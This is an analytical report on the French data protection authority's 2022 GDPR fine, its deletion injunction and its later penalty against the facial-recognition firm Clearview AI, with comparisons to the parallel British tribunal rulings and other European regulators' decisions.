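# The CNIL's €20 million fine on Clearview AI

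## Clearview's database and the French investigation

On 17 October 2022 the French data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million. Clearview had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them, and was selling access to a search engine that could identify a stranger from a single picture. The CNIL also ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in France without a legal ground and to delete the data it already held.

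The CNIL acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, including a photograph if somebody could recognise the face in it. A company that collects or uses such data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent. People can ask a company what data it holds on them and, in some circumstances, require it to erase that data. The GDPR can also apply to a company with no office in the EU if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there.

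Every EU country has its own authority to enforce the GDPR. France's, the CNIL, dates from the Data Protection Act of 1978, long before the regulation. It is independent of the government, and ministers cannot oppose its action. According to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025), its college has 18 members, including six from the high courts and four parliamentarians.

Within that college, the CNIL separates accusation from judgment. The Chair, Marie-Laure Denis in this case, opens investigations and can order a company to comply with the law. The restricted committee decides on fines. It sat with five members in the Clearview case and has its own chair, then Alexandre Linden. When Denis refers a case to the committee, she may appoint a rapporteur, who examines the file and reports on the breaches he or she considers established. Under the rules in the CNIL's *The steps of the procedure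 of sanction* (2020), the rapporteur must be a commissioner who does not sit on the committee. This arrangement resembles a prosecutor and a court, except that both belong to the same authority.

### How the system works

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in New York in 2017, and the company worked in near secrecy until the *New York Times* exposed it in January 2020. The CNIL's sanction decision, *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), gives the main official account of its product in the French case. Because Clearview had explained little, the committee based its description on information from other European regulators, public sources such as the company's privacy policy, and complaints. Clearview never appeared before the committee to dispute this description.

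Clearview's software scans freely accessible pages on millions of websites and copies every image that shows a face. The committee named social networks such as Twitter and Facebook, employers' pages with staff photographs, blogs, and YouTube videos, from which the software extracts images. The software takes images from social networks if they are visible without logging in at the time of collection, and from other sites if a search engine could reach them. It does not filter by age, so it collects pictures of children as well as adults. The only exclusion the committee recorded was a block on a few hundred web addresses associated with some of the most visited "adult" sites.

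A person can be in the database without ever having posted a picture, because an employer or a newspaper posted one. Barbey (2022) pointed out in *Quelques photos sur internet suffisent à créer un gabarit biométrique*, a Swiss legal commentary on the case, that Clearview keeps the photographs it has already copied. Making a profile private therefore protects only later pictures, and deleting the original does not remove Clearview's copy.

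The software then computes a biometric template from each photograph, which is a numerical description of the face derived from points on it. The English translation of the decision uses the term "mathematical hash", which may mislead readers who know the word from cryptography, where the smallest change to the input gives a completely different output. Two photographs of the same person should instead produce similar templates, even if they were taken years apart and in different light, because the search depends on that similarity.

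A customer begins a search by uploading a picture of a face, for example a still from a security camera. The software computes a template from it in the same way, searches the database for sufficiently similar templates, and returns the photographs they belong to. Each photograph comes with the address of the web page where Clearview found it, and sometimes with metadata embedded in the file, such as where the picture was taken.

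The web addresses matter as much as the pictures. Clearview does not need to store a name with each face, because the address of a photograph on a social network will very probably lead to the account of the person in it, and a press article may reveal much more. Uploading one photograph can therefore bring together pages that nobody had connected, such as a company's staff list, a holiday album and a report of a demonstration. However, the matches are based on resemblance, so the results can include a photograph of someone else who looks similar enough. The CNIL noted that the results are subject to a margin of technical error.

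The restricted committee assessed collection, templates and search as a single processing operation because they share the purpose of selling a search engine for faces.

Clearview's database grew quickly during the French case. *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI’s facial recognition service* (Meyer, 2021) reported on a set of complaints against the company in May 2021, when Clearview's own figure was more than 3 billion images. The CNIL put the total at more than 10 billion by December 2021 and more than 20 billion in October 2022. For comparison, Barbey cited a *New York Times* figure of 411 million images for the FBI. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in October 2025, said the company claimed to have more than 60 billion photographs. The figure commonly given in 2026 is more than 70 billion.

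These figures count images, not people, and one person may appear in hundreds. Nobody has published a count of the French faces, but the CNIL reasoned that the faces of several million people in France appear in publicly accessible photographs or videos, and that Clearview's collection was likely to affect them because it has no geographical limit.

Clearview sells mainly to the police. It describes its service as a research tool for law enforcement to identify the perpetrators and victims of crimes. In March 2022, Barbey reported that more than 3,000 American police departments were using it. Private companies have also used it, including, according to noyb, Walmart and Bank of America. In 2022, however, Clearview agreed to sell only to government bodies in the United States to settle a lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union. Ukraine's defence ministry began using the software in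 March 2022, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract in 2025.

### The complaints and the questionnaire

The French case began with several complaints that the CNIL received between May and December 2020 from people who had tried and failed to see the data Clearview held on them or to have it erased. In July, the privacy company Jumbo Privacy (2020) announced that its chief strategy officer had complained to the CNIL after discovering that Clearview held a series of photographs of her.

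In one of the complaints the restricted committee later relied on, a woman asked for her data through an agent. Clearview acknowledged the request and directed her to an online platform. More than two months and three further e-mails later, it asked for a photograph and an identity document, and directed her to the platform again. After four months, the agent sent a letter of formal notice. She finally received the result of a search on her face, with a link to the company's privacy policy. A complainant who had asked for erasure received no reply.

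On 26 August 2020 Denis ordered an investigation, which the CNIL carried out on paper. On 27 October it sent Clearview a questionnaire about the company's processing, two of the complaints, and the organisations based in France or elsewhere in the EU that were using the service or had used it. Clearview replied on 27 November. That letter was the only answer to its questions that the CNIL recorded from the company, and the committee later described it as very partial. When the CNIL asked which legal basis Clearview relied on, the company gave none.

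Several other European regulators gave the CNIL some of the information it lacked about how Clearview's software worked. Article 61 of the GDPR obliges national authorities to assist one another.

On 27 May 2021 the CNIL received a complaint from Privacy International, a campaigning organisation based in London, one of five that activists filed across Europe that day. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists Privacy International's own complaints to the British and French authorities, and those of the Hermes Centre to the Italian authority, Homo Digitalis to the Greek and noyb to the Austrian. Until then, individual complaints had been scattered and the Hamburg and Swedish authorities had acted in isolation. The organisations wanted the regulators to act together.

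The complainants had a practical reason to file in five countries, because each national authority could act against Clearview only for its own territory. A French order would not protect people in Italy. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU normally deals with one lead authority for its cross-border processing, but Clearview has no such establishment.

The complaints of 2020 had come from people with individual grievances. Privacy International challenged the whole business, using a number of access requests and its own technical and legal analysis. It argued that the GDPR applied to Clearview and that the company had no lawful basis for collecting faces. It also argued that people who put photographs online do not thereby make their biometric data public, and that the separate directive on data processing by law enforcement barred police forces in the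 EU from using such a tool.

### The formal notice

Denis issued a formal notice (*mise en demeure*, translated by the CNIL as "order") on 26 November 2021. It was narrower than Privacy International's complaint, and Denis left out police use of the tool. She relied on Article 6 of the GDPR, which covers legal basis, and Articles 12, 15 and 17, which cover the rights of access and erasure.

The notice gave Clearview two months to stop collecting and using, without a legal basis, the data of people on French territory, and to delete what it had stored. Barbey reported that the company also had to make access easier for people who asked for their data and act on erasure requests. Answering the outstanding letters would have taken Clearview little effort. The first demand was harder because it affected how the product itself worked. Software that copies every face it finds has no obvious way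 of telling which belong to people in France.

A formal notice is public only if the CNIL decides to publish it. Denis and two vice-chairs met on 6 December and decided to publish this one, partly because the database was so large and partly because most of the people in it did not know it existed. The CNIL's *Decision of the Executive Committee* (2021) added that the notice was not a sanction. If Clearview complied in time, the CNIL would close the case and announce the closure.

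The notice became public on 16 December, which some later accounts give as the date of the order itself. Clearview responded to the press the same day. Rosemain (2021), in *France rebukes U.S. AI company for privacy breaches*, quoted Ton-That, then chief executive, as saying that the company had no place of business or customers in France or the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. He also said he was "heartbroken" that some people in France had misinterpreted its work.

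This legal position was arguable, at least on its face, and Clearview could have put it to the CNIL, but it sent nothing. The two-month deadline passed early in 2022. Denis sent a reminder on 3 March and the CNIL's staff sent another on 4 April, both without result. Barbey, an outside observer, noted on 11 March that the deadline had passed and the CNIL had not announced the closure of the case, and concluded that Clearview had presumably not complied.

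### From an order to a sanction

After Clearview did not respond, Denis could send more reminders or refer the matter to the restricted committee. She could close the case only if the company complied, and she had no power to fine it for ignoring her.

Under Article 20 of the French Data Protection Act, if a company fails to meet its GDPR obligations, the CNIL's Chair may refer it to the committee with or without first issuing a formal notice. The notice to Clearview had offered it a chance to avoid a penalty, but the company let the deadline and two reminders pass, so there was little reason to keep the offer open.

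On 2 June 2022 Denis appointed Claude Castelluccia, a member of the CNIL's college, as rapporteur. The CNIL notified Clearview of his report on 14 July. The procedure is adversarial at this stage, so Clearview was entitled to answer the report in writing and then argue its case at a hearing, but it filed no observations. The CNIL summoned the company to a session on 13 October in a letter that was signed for on 20 September. Castelluccia presented his findings at the session, which no one attended on Clearview's behalf.

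The committee adopted its decision four days later, about 29 months after the first complaints. It still had to establish for itself that the GDPR applied and that Clearview had broken it, but it had only one party's arguments to consider. In its findings on the breaches, it repeatedly recorded that the company had made no observations in its defence.

The committee punished Clearview for the breaches that Denis had identified in the notice, and also for breaching its duty to cooperate with the CNIL by failing to answer it. Replying without changing its practices would still have left Clearview processing the data without a legal basis. Privacy International's description of the fine as a penalty for failing to comply with the order is therefore slightly too simple.

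The CNIL published the decision on 20 October 2022. Clearview again replied through the press, denying that the CNIL had jurisdiction over it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*.

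## Why the CNIL found the database unlawful

Before finding any breach, the CNIL's restricted committee had to establish that the GDPR applied to Clearview, a company in New York. Under Article 3(2), the regulation covers a company with no EU establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. Clearview offered nothing to the people in its photographs, so the CNIL relied on the monitoring condition in Article 3(2)(b).

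### Whether a face search monitors behaviour

The GDPR does not define monitoring. Under recital 24, one of the explanatory notes that precede its articles, an authority should ask whether people are tracked on the internet and might then be profiled. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, reliability or movements.

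The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, said in its November 2019 guidelines that collecting or analysing personal data online does not always count as monitoring. An authority has to consider the company's purpose and, in particular, any later behavioural analysis or profiling. The committee quoted this passage, so it had to show that Clearview did more than collect pictures.

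The committee called the search result a behavioural profile because the linked pages can reveal a person's tastes and activities, and the metadata sometimes reveals a location. It added that posting a photograph is itself behaviour, because it reflects a choice about how much of one's life to expose. People who live in the EU do most of these things there, so the behaviour also meets Article 3(2)(b)'s requirement that it take place in the EU.

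The committee considered that being able to call up a person's profile at any moment amounts to monitoring. Monitoring normally suggests observation over time, and a Clearview search is a single event, but the committee noted that a customer can repeat the search. Clearview updates its database regularly, so successive results show how the information about a person changes.

According to the committee, the processing only has to be "related to" monitoring, so it would not help Clearview to reply that it identifies people and has no interest in their behaviour. Even if Clearview's purpose is to identify people, the way it does so produces a profile.

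The CNIL's argument depends mostly on the links to the source pages, because its points about location data and repeated searches are weaker. The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a British judgment on the same software, contains facts that the CNIL did not have. Clearview searched 3 billion of its images in January 2022 and estimated that only 2% carried location data, which websites usually remove when someone uploads a picture. Repeated searches are also an unreliable record of a person's life online, because Clearview does not copy every image and may collect a photograph long after it was posted.

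The committee was also slightly inconsistent about when a profile is created. It wrote that the processing creates a profile of everyone whose data Clearview collects, but later that a profile is created in response to a search, which would mean that people nobody has searched for have no profile yet.

What Clearview does also does not fully match the definition of profiling. Its software measures how similar two faces are, and the First-tier Tribunal found that only the customer draws conclusions about the person's habits or movements. The committee had found that the system makes such an evaluation possible, not that Clearview carries one out. The committee's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the words "related to", whose meaning became a central dispute in the British case.

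After finding that the GDPR applied, the committee confirmed its own authority. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56. The CNIL could therefore decide the case under Article 55 without the agreement of other authorities, but only for France.

### No legal basis

The first and most serious breach concerned Article 6. Neither Clearview's reply to the questionnaire nor its privacy policy named a legal basis, so the CNIL assessed the six possible bases itself.

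Clearview had not obtained anyone's consent. The committee found that four other legal bases did not apply to this kind of processing: performing a contract with the person, complying with a legal obligation, protecting someone's vital interests, and carrying out a public task. On the public task, the committee had already found that Clearview, which presents its product as a tool for law enforcement, processes the data solely for commercial purposes, even if police forces in some countries use the search engine.

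That left legitimate interests, the only legal basis that could plausibly cover a private database of this kind. It allows processing that is necessary for an interest of the company or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The balance depends partly on what those people reasonably expect and on any relationship they have with the company.

Although the photographs were already public, the committee said that public data remains personal data and that the GDPR contains no general permission to reuse it. The committee cited a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, in which the regulators accepted that publication can count in a company's favour, but only if people published the data with a reasonable expectation of further use, for instance in research.

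The committee then weighed Clearview's economic interest in running its database against the large number of pictures it may hold of one person, the details of private life that accompany them, the biometric template, and the extremely high number of people affected. These people have no relationship with Clearview, and most have never heard of it. People who post a photograph can expect strangers to look at it occasionally, but the committee did not accept that they could expect it to be used for facial recognition. It concluded that the intrusion was disproportionate to the company's commercial and financial interests.

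The point about expectations is persuasive, especially for people whose pictures somebody else posted. It rests partly on ignorance of Clearview, which publicity about the case would reduce, but people who have read about the company still have no relationship with it.

The committee's weighing of interests is more open to challenge. Article 6 allows for the interests of third parties, and a lawyer for Clearview would surely have raised the interest of the police in identifying a murderer or an abused child. This matters more than a company's revenue. The committee avoided weighing that interest by treating the processing as purely commercial, and Clearview was not there to object. The result would probably have been the same, because Clearview copies every face it can find, and the police have no reason to look for most of the people in the database.

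### Access, erasure and cooperation

The committee's findings on access rest largely on the case of the woman who had requested her data through an agent. Article 15 gives people a right to their data and to an explanation of how a company uses it, including the purposes, the recipients and the source. The woman eventually received search results and a link to the privacy policy, which the CNIL called a partial answer because they did not provide this explanation.

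Clearview's handling of the complainant's request breached Article 12, which requires a company to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. Clearview answered her only after seven letters and more than four months. It had also insisted on a copy of her identity document, although she had already supplied a photograph and enough information to identify her.

Clearview needs a picture to answer such a request because it finds people by their faces, and the committee did not object to that. The British regulator, however, alleged that asking for photographs may have discouraged people who wanted to object to Clearview's use of their data, according to SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*.

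Clearview's privacy policy gave the committee evidence of a general failure, which one badly handled request would not have proved. The policy let people request access only twice a year, and only to data collected in the previous twelve months. Nothing in the file suggested that Clearview deleted its data after twelve months, so it could refuse to show a person an older photograph that was still available to customers. The committee found no basis for the twelve-month limit.

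Clearview had not replied to the complainant who asked it to erase her data. Article 17 obliges a company to delete data it has processed unlawfully when the person asks. The committee had already found that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6, so the company had to erase her data. If Clearview had shown a valid legal basis, she would have needed another ground for erasure.

The last breach was of Article 31, the duty to cooperate with the authority. The committee found that Clearview had answered only part of the questionnaire and later failed to respond at all, which was hardly in doubt. But the duty applies only to companies that the GDPR covers, so this finding, like all the others, depends on the committee being right about behavioural monitoring.

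The CNIL did not list Article 9 among the breaches. That article generally prohibits using biometric data to identify a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. Denis had not cited it in her notice, although facial recognition would seem an obvious case for it. The committee mentioned Article 9 only when explaining the fine, noting that biometric templates count as sensitive data. The CNIL therefore never ruled on Privacy International's argument that posting a photograph does not make one's biometric data public.

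### Clearview's objection and the British case

Article 3(2)(b) covers companies without an EU establishment and depends on where the people being monitored are. Clearview's public objection that it has no office or customers in the EU therefore does not settle the matter. The dispute is over whether Clearview does anything related to monitoring, a point the company has argued at length in the United Kingdom.

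British rulings are a useful test of the CNIL's reasoning, though they do not bind the CNIL or the French courts, because the UK kept Article 3(2)(b) almost unchanged after Brexit, replacing references to the EU with references to the UK. The case also covers processing before the end of 2020, when the EU regulation itself still applied in the UK.

On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, issued two notices against Clearview. One imposed a fine of £7,552,800, then worth €9 million. The other ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete what it had, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*. The ICO alleged more breaches than the CNIL later found, including a breach of Article 9.

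Clearview appealed in June 2022. It denied the breaches, but the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, first considered whether the ICO had any power over the company. Clearview argued that its search engine served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. It said that its software could not recognise or analyse behaviour, and that it knew of no customer using the results to monitor behaviour. It also relied on Article 2(2)(a), which excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law".

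In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted part of this. It took behaviour to mean what a person does, such as where they go, whom they associate with or what they carry. Identifying someone would not count as monitoring behaviour on its own. But the tribunal held that Clearview's customers do monitor behaviour, even with a single search, because they wanted to know more than a name. In one example, a search helped the authorities find and detain a wanted person who had posted travel plans online.

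In the tribunal's view, Clearview did not itself monitor people's behaviour, because sorting faces by mathematical similarity reveals nothing about what people do. But its processing was related to its customers' monitoring, which could not take place without the database. That met the territorial test, though for a different reason from the CNIL's.

The tribunal still ruled for Clearview. Both sides agreed that the GDPR could not regulate foreign governments, and the tribunal had accepted unchallenged evidence that all of Clearview's customers carried out law enforcement or national security functions. The tribunal concluded that Clearview's own processing also fell outside EU law, so the ICO had no power to issue the notices. The CNIL had not examined this objection, and its section on whether the GDPR applied dealt only with Article 3.

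### The Upper Tribunal and the Court of Appeal

In *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*, decided in October 2025, three Upper Tribunal judges upheld three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. They ruled that the First-tier Tribunal had been wrong to place Clearview's customers outside the regulation under Article 2(2)(a), to place Clearview itself outside it, and to find that Clearview did not monitor behaviour. The unsuccessful ground concerned a trial in 2019 and 2020 in which British users made 721 searches. The ICO had not pressed this point in its submissions to the First-tier Tribunal.

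The judges rejected the objection about foreign states, holding that Article 2(2)(a) concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member countries and does not cover private companies that work for governments elsewhere. Foreign governments have their own protection under international law, but the judges saw no reason to extend it to Clearview, which is not a government.

The Upper Tribunal also rejected the idea that monitoring requires someone to watch. A hotel that records its lobby with a security camera monitors the people who pass through, even if nobody views the recording, because the hotel makes the recording so that someone can consult it later. The tribunal applied the same reasoning to Clearview, which gathers pictures and other information, arranges them by face and keeps them ready for customers.

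The evidence included what Clearview had gathered about one man. He appeared repeatedly with the same child, which suggested that he might be a father. Other pictures showed him drinking, performing music and carrying a handgun, and there were also police mugshots. Clearview had all this ready to search before any customer uploaded his face.

This reading removes the inconsistency in the CNIL's account. If monitoring begins when Clearview collects and sorts the data, it doesn't matter whether a profile exists before a search. But the reading is broad. In an earlier case, *Soriano v Forensic News*, a Court of Appeal judge observed that merely collecting data about someone's behaviour might not be enough. The Upper Tribunal accepted that collection alone was unlikely to be enough, and relied on the automated sorting and the prospect of later profiling.

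The judges added that Article 3(2)(b) would apply even if only Clearview's customers monitored anyone. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of "related to" decided the question. She argued for a narrower meaning because the law applies abroad. The judges replied that this is the provision's express purpose. They did not agree with the CNIL on the territorial test out of deference to the continental authorities, since they had declined to rely on decisions against Clearview by three other European regulators.

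The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had committed the alleged breaches, which no British tribunal has yet ruled on. The Upper Tribunal's judgment therefore supports the CNIL on jurisdiction but adds no support for its findings on legal basis, access or erasure.

Clearview took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. The appeal concerns the territorial scope of both the EU and the UK regulation (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, which intervened in support of the regulator. Clearview disputes that it monitors behaviour itself and that its processing relates to its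 customers' monitoring. It also argues that, even if the two are related, its services to foreign states take that processing outside the regulation.

Some grounds of the appeal matter more than others. According to Privacy International, Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities, so the whole appeal must fail if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour. Privacy International opposes Clearview, but its reading follows from how the grounds relate to one another.

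*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This argument has some support because the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's technology cannot determine where the people in its photographs live. But the company can exclude some images by location. After a settlement in May 2022, it blocked photographs with location data from Illinois and stopped creating templates from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses.

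No Court of Appeal judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the alleged breaches and the £7.5 million fine go back to the First-tier Tribunal, unless the company obtains a further appeal.

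## The fine, the deletion order and the €5.2 million penalty

In October 2022 the restricted committee fined Clearview €20 million for past violations and issued an injunction on its future conduct, with a daily penalty for non-compliance. Under that penalty, the committee ordered Clearview to pay a further €5.2 million in April 2023.

### How the committee arrived at €20 million

The GDPR has two ceilings for fines. Lesser breaches, such as failing to cooperate with an authority, carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For breaches of the basic principles, the ceiling is €20 million or 4%. Clearview's breaches on legal basis, access and erasure all fell under the higher ceiling.

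The 4% limit exceeds €20 million only for companies with annual turnover above €500 million. The CNIL asked Clearview for its turnover, but Clearview did not provide it. The CNIL cited press reports that valued the company at €130 million in early 2021. A company worth that much is very unlikely to have an annual turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine was almost certainly €20 million, and the committee imposed the full amount.

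The €20 million fine was heavy for a company of Clearview's size, at about 15% of its valuation in the press. The same maximum applies to a company with annual sales of €500 million, for which it would be only 4% of sales. Since the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate as well as effective and dissuasive, Clearview could have argued that it was too small to pay the full amount, but it would have had to show the CNIL its accounts.

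The committee justified the amount by citing the scale of the database, the intrusiveness of the processing and the use of biometric data. It noted that the pages linked to a face can reveal political opinions, religious beliefs and leisure interests. It called the lack of a legal basis extremely serious, and found that Clearview had clearly shown it did not wish to cooperate.

Clearview's silence counted against it twice, as a breach of its duty to cooperate and as a reason for a larger fine. This was probably lawful, because the committee must consider a company's cooperation when setting a fine. But the committee set a single sum for all the breaches, so nobody can tell how much the silence added. Clearview's lack of a legal basis would probably have justified most or all of the fine by itself.

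The committee also ordered the publication of its decision, mainly to inform the many people who did not know that the database existed. It allowed the published version to name Clearview for only two years. According to the CNIL's *Order to comply or sanction against an organisation*, the CNIL stops identifying an organisation in the public version of a decision when the period set in that decision ends.

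### What Clearview had to do

In its injunction, the CNIL (2022) ordered Clearview not to collect or process, without a legal basis, the personal data of people who are on French territory ("qui se trouvent sur le territoire français" in the French text, which prevails over the English translation). Clearview also had to delete the data it held on them, including that of the complainant whose erasure request it had ignored. Before deleting anything, it had to answer the access requests it had already received, since it could otherwise have destroyed the data people had asked to see.

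The words "without a legal basis" in the injunction meant that Clearview could have kept French faces if it had found a valid basis. But the committee's findings had left only consent, which a company that copies strangers' photographs from millions of websites has no practical way to obtain.

Clearview had two months from formal notification of the decision to comply and send the committee proof. After that, a penalty of €100,000 would accrue for each day of delay, the maximum under French law. At this rate, the penalty would exceed the fine after 200 days and reach €36.5 million in a year.

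The committee said that a periodic penalty should reflect the seriousness of the breaches and the company's ability to pay, and that the unlawful processing contributed indirectly to Clearview's profits. It had little evidence of Clearview's ability to pay, since the only financial figure it cited was the press valuation. Setting the penalty at the maximum makes more sense as pressure on a company that had ignored a formal notice and two reminders.

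Clearview had four months from notification to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, but apparently did not. Privacy International records Clearview's appeal against the British fine and the extra penalty in France, but no French appeal. No French court therefore seems to have examined the CNIL's reasoning on jurisdiction, the size of the fine or the terms of the injunction. Clearview told the press that the injunction was impossible to obey, but an appeal would have been the obvious place to argue this.

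### Whether Clearview could delete French faces

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2022), an extract from a TechCrunch article published the day the CNIL announced the fine, includes Ton-That's statement. He said that nobody can determine French citizenship from a public photograph alone, and that deleting French residents' data was therefore impossible.

The first half of this is true but irrelevant, because the injunction does not mention citizenship. It covers a Canadian student in Lyon but not a French engineer living in Montreal. Ton-That also switched from citizens to residents in a single sentence, although the two groups are different.

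His objection is stronger when applied to location. Read strictly, the injunction would require Clearview to know where everyone in its database is now, but a photograph taken in Marseille ten years ago does not show where the person in it is today. The committee did not explain when someone has to be in France for the injunction to cover them, or how Clearview should find out.

But Clearview also holds location data for some of its images. In the British case, it estimated that 2% of images had such data. If that share held for the whole database of 20 billion images, about 400 million would have it. Location data is an imperfect guide to where someone lives, since a picture taken at the Eiffel Tower may show a tourist. It would also miss almost everyone, because the other 98% of images have none.

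The web addresses are more useful because Clearview stores one with every photograph. Many French websites have addresses ending in ".fr", and the site of a French town council or regional newspaper is easy to recognise even without that ending. Clearview could delete everything it had copied from such sites and stop visiting them. It had already used words in web addresses to exclude some sites connected with Illinois. The method would work much less well for global social networks, where a photograph's address usually doesn't indicate a country.

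In principle, Clearview could go further by using its own search engine. If it found a face on the staff page of a company in Toulouse, it could search for that face and delete matching photographs it had collected from other websites. Some matches would be wrong, but Clearview would then lose only a stranger's photograph. The more serious objection is that Clearview would be running facial recognition on millions of people who had never agreed to it, even if the purpose was to delete their photographs.

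Deleted faces could also return to the database, because Clearview would collect photographs of many of the same people again from other pages. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a template of each deleted face and check new photographs against it, which means retaining the kind of data it was supposed to delete. Otherwise, it would have to stop collecting from any site where French faces are likely to appear.

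*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, pointed to an apparent contradiction in Clearview's position, since the company said in a separate case before the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data. This undermines any general claim that Clearview cannot delete European data, but it does not answer Ton-That's objection, because removing specified records is much easier than finding every person in a country.

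The complainant who wanted her data erased had identified herself, and the injunction expressly included her, so Clearview did not need to work out from a photograph whether she was in France. It could have dealt with her request and the outstanding access requests without solving that problem for everyone else in its database.

Clearview could therefore have deleted some of the data, probably without losing much business. The company says it has no customers in France or the EU, and American police officers presumably have limited use for the staff pages of French companies. Clearview would mainly have had to build filters and accept some gaps in its database.

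To comply fully, Clearview would have to be sure of excluding everyone in France, which would mean excluding every face whose location it did not know. Clearview cannot tell where most of the people in its photographs are, so this would remove most of the database and destroy the product in its present form. Clearview's argument in the British case that a deletion order could end its business is therefore plausible.

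This creates a difficulty for the CNIL, whose authority covers only France, because Clearview can fully obey the injunction only by deleting photographs of people all over the world. On the other hand, Clearview chose to build software that does not check where a face comes from. It would be strange if a company could escape the law by collecting so indiscriminately that it could no longer sort what it had.

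Given the practical difficulty, Clearview had good reason to ask for more time, propose filters or seek a clearer definition of who was covered, but not to send nothing.

### The penalty of April 2023

A periodic penalty accrues automatically, but the company owes a fixed sum only once the restricted committee sets the amount in a second decision. The committee did this on 13 April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice that the CNIL wrote and the EDPB republished. The CNIL's official list of sanctions (CNIL, 2026) dates the decision 17 April. The CNIL made the decision public on 10 May.

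The committee acted because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance within the two months. The injunction placed the burden of proof on the company, so the CNIL did not need to find French faces in the database. This was sensible because the database is in the United States and outsiders can do little to check it. When Solomon's reporters asked Clearview whether it held data on one of their colleagues in the EU, the company did not answer.

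The €5.2 million was a penalty for failing to comply with the CNIL's injunction, not a surcharge on the unpaid fine. The CNIL's English terms contribute to confusion between the two. Its notice called the sum an "overdue penalty payment" and classified the decision as an administrative fine. Its list of sanctions refers to the "liquidation of the fine", but gives the reason as a failure to respond to the injunction. Lomas (2023), in *France*, quoted a CNIL spokesperson who confirmed that Clearview had paid nothing but attributed the new penalty to the company's continued failure to comply. Clearview would still have been liable for the periodic penalty if it had paid the €20 million promptly but kept the photographs.

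The amount is harder to explain. At €100,000 a day, €5.2 million corresponds to 52 days. If the two months had started on the day of the decision, 17 October 2022, the penalty would have begun to run on 17 December. By 13 April, about 117 days later, it would have reached €11.7 million, more than twice what the committee imposed.

In its announcement the CNIL gave neither a number of days nor a reason for the lower figure. The daily penalty may have started more than two months after the decision, because the two-month period ran from notification. If the committee charged the full rate up to 13 April, the 52 days would have begun around 20 February 2023, and Clearview would have received the decision around 20 December 2022. That would be a long delay, but formal delivery to a company abroad can be slow.

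The committee may also have stopped counting before it met, for example when the rapporteur finished examining the file. If the notification came early, the 52 days would have ended in the first half of February. Or the committee may have decided that the full amount was too high.

The €5.2 million is also exactly 4% of €130 million, the valuation that the committee had cited in October, but this is probably a coincidence. The rules on fines apply the 4% to turnover, and the French provision on periodic penalties sets only a daily maximum. The CNIL has not indicated that it calculated the penalty from the valuation, so a count of 52 days remains the simpler explanation.

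The €5.2 million penalty was exceptional for the CNIL. The largest of the other liquidations it lists from 2022 to early April 2026 is €25,000, against a company that sent marketing e-mails for advertisers. Most are below €5,000. A notary who had only partly complied with an injunction owed €1,000 in 2022, and a home care company that had anonymised data late owed €10,000 in 2023. These cases are only loosely comparable, because the daily rates and the breaches differed. Still, they suggest that Clearview would have fared better if it had deleted some data and documented the deletion.

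The same list, whose last entry is dated 2 April 2026, shows no second penalty liquidation against a facial recognition company. If the injunction remained in force and Clearview still had not complied, the penalty for the 1,085 days between 13 April 2023 and that date would come to €108.5 million at the full rate. Clearview does not owe this money unless the committee liquidates it, and a further decision would have had little practical effect while the company was ignoring the first two.

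## Other European decisions and the attempts to collect

Authorities in Hamburg, Italy, Greece, Austria and the Netherlands, some before the CNIL and others after it, also concluded that Clearview was breaking the GDPR, and three of them fined the company. By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of the fines, and no report of a payment had appeared by early December 2026.

### The parallel decisions

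The earliest case began in Hamburg, where Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, had found pictures of himself in Clearview's database. Clearview answered a March 2020 questionnaire from the city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) on time but vaguely, and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it, according to the authority's annual report, *29. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2021). After a second evasive reply, the authority issued an order on 14 August that threatened a penalty of €10,000 for each unanswered question. The order covered 17 groups of questions, according to the German announcement *Auskunftsheranziehungsbescheid gegen Clearview AI erlassen*, so the company risked €170,000. Clearview then answered adequately.

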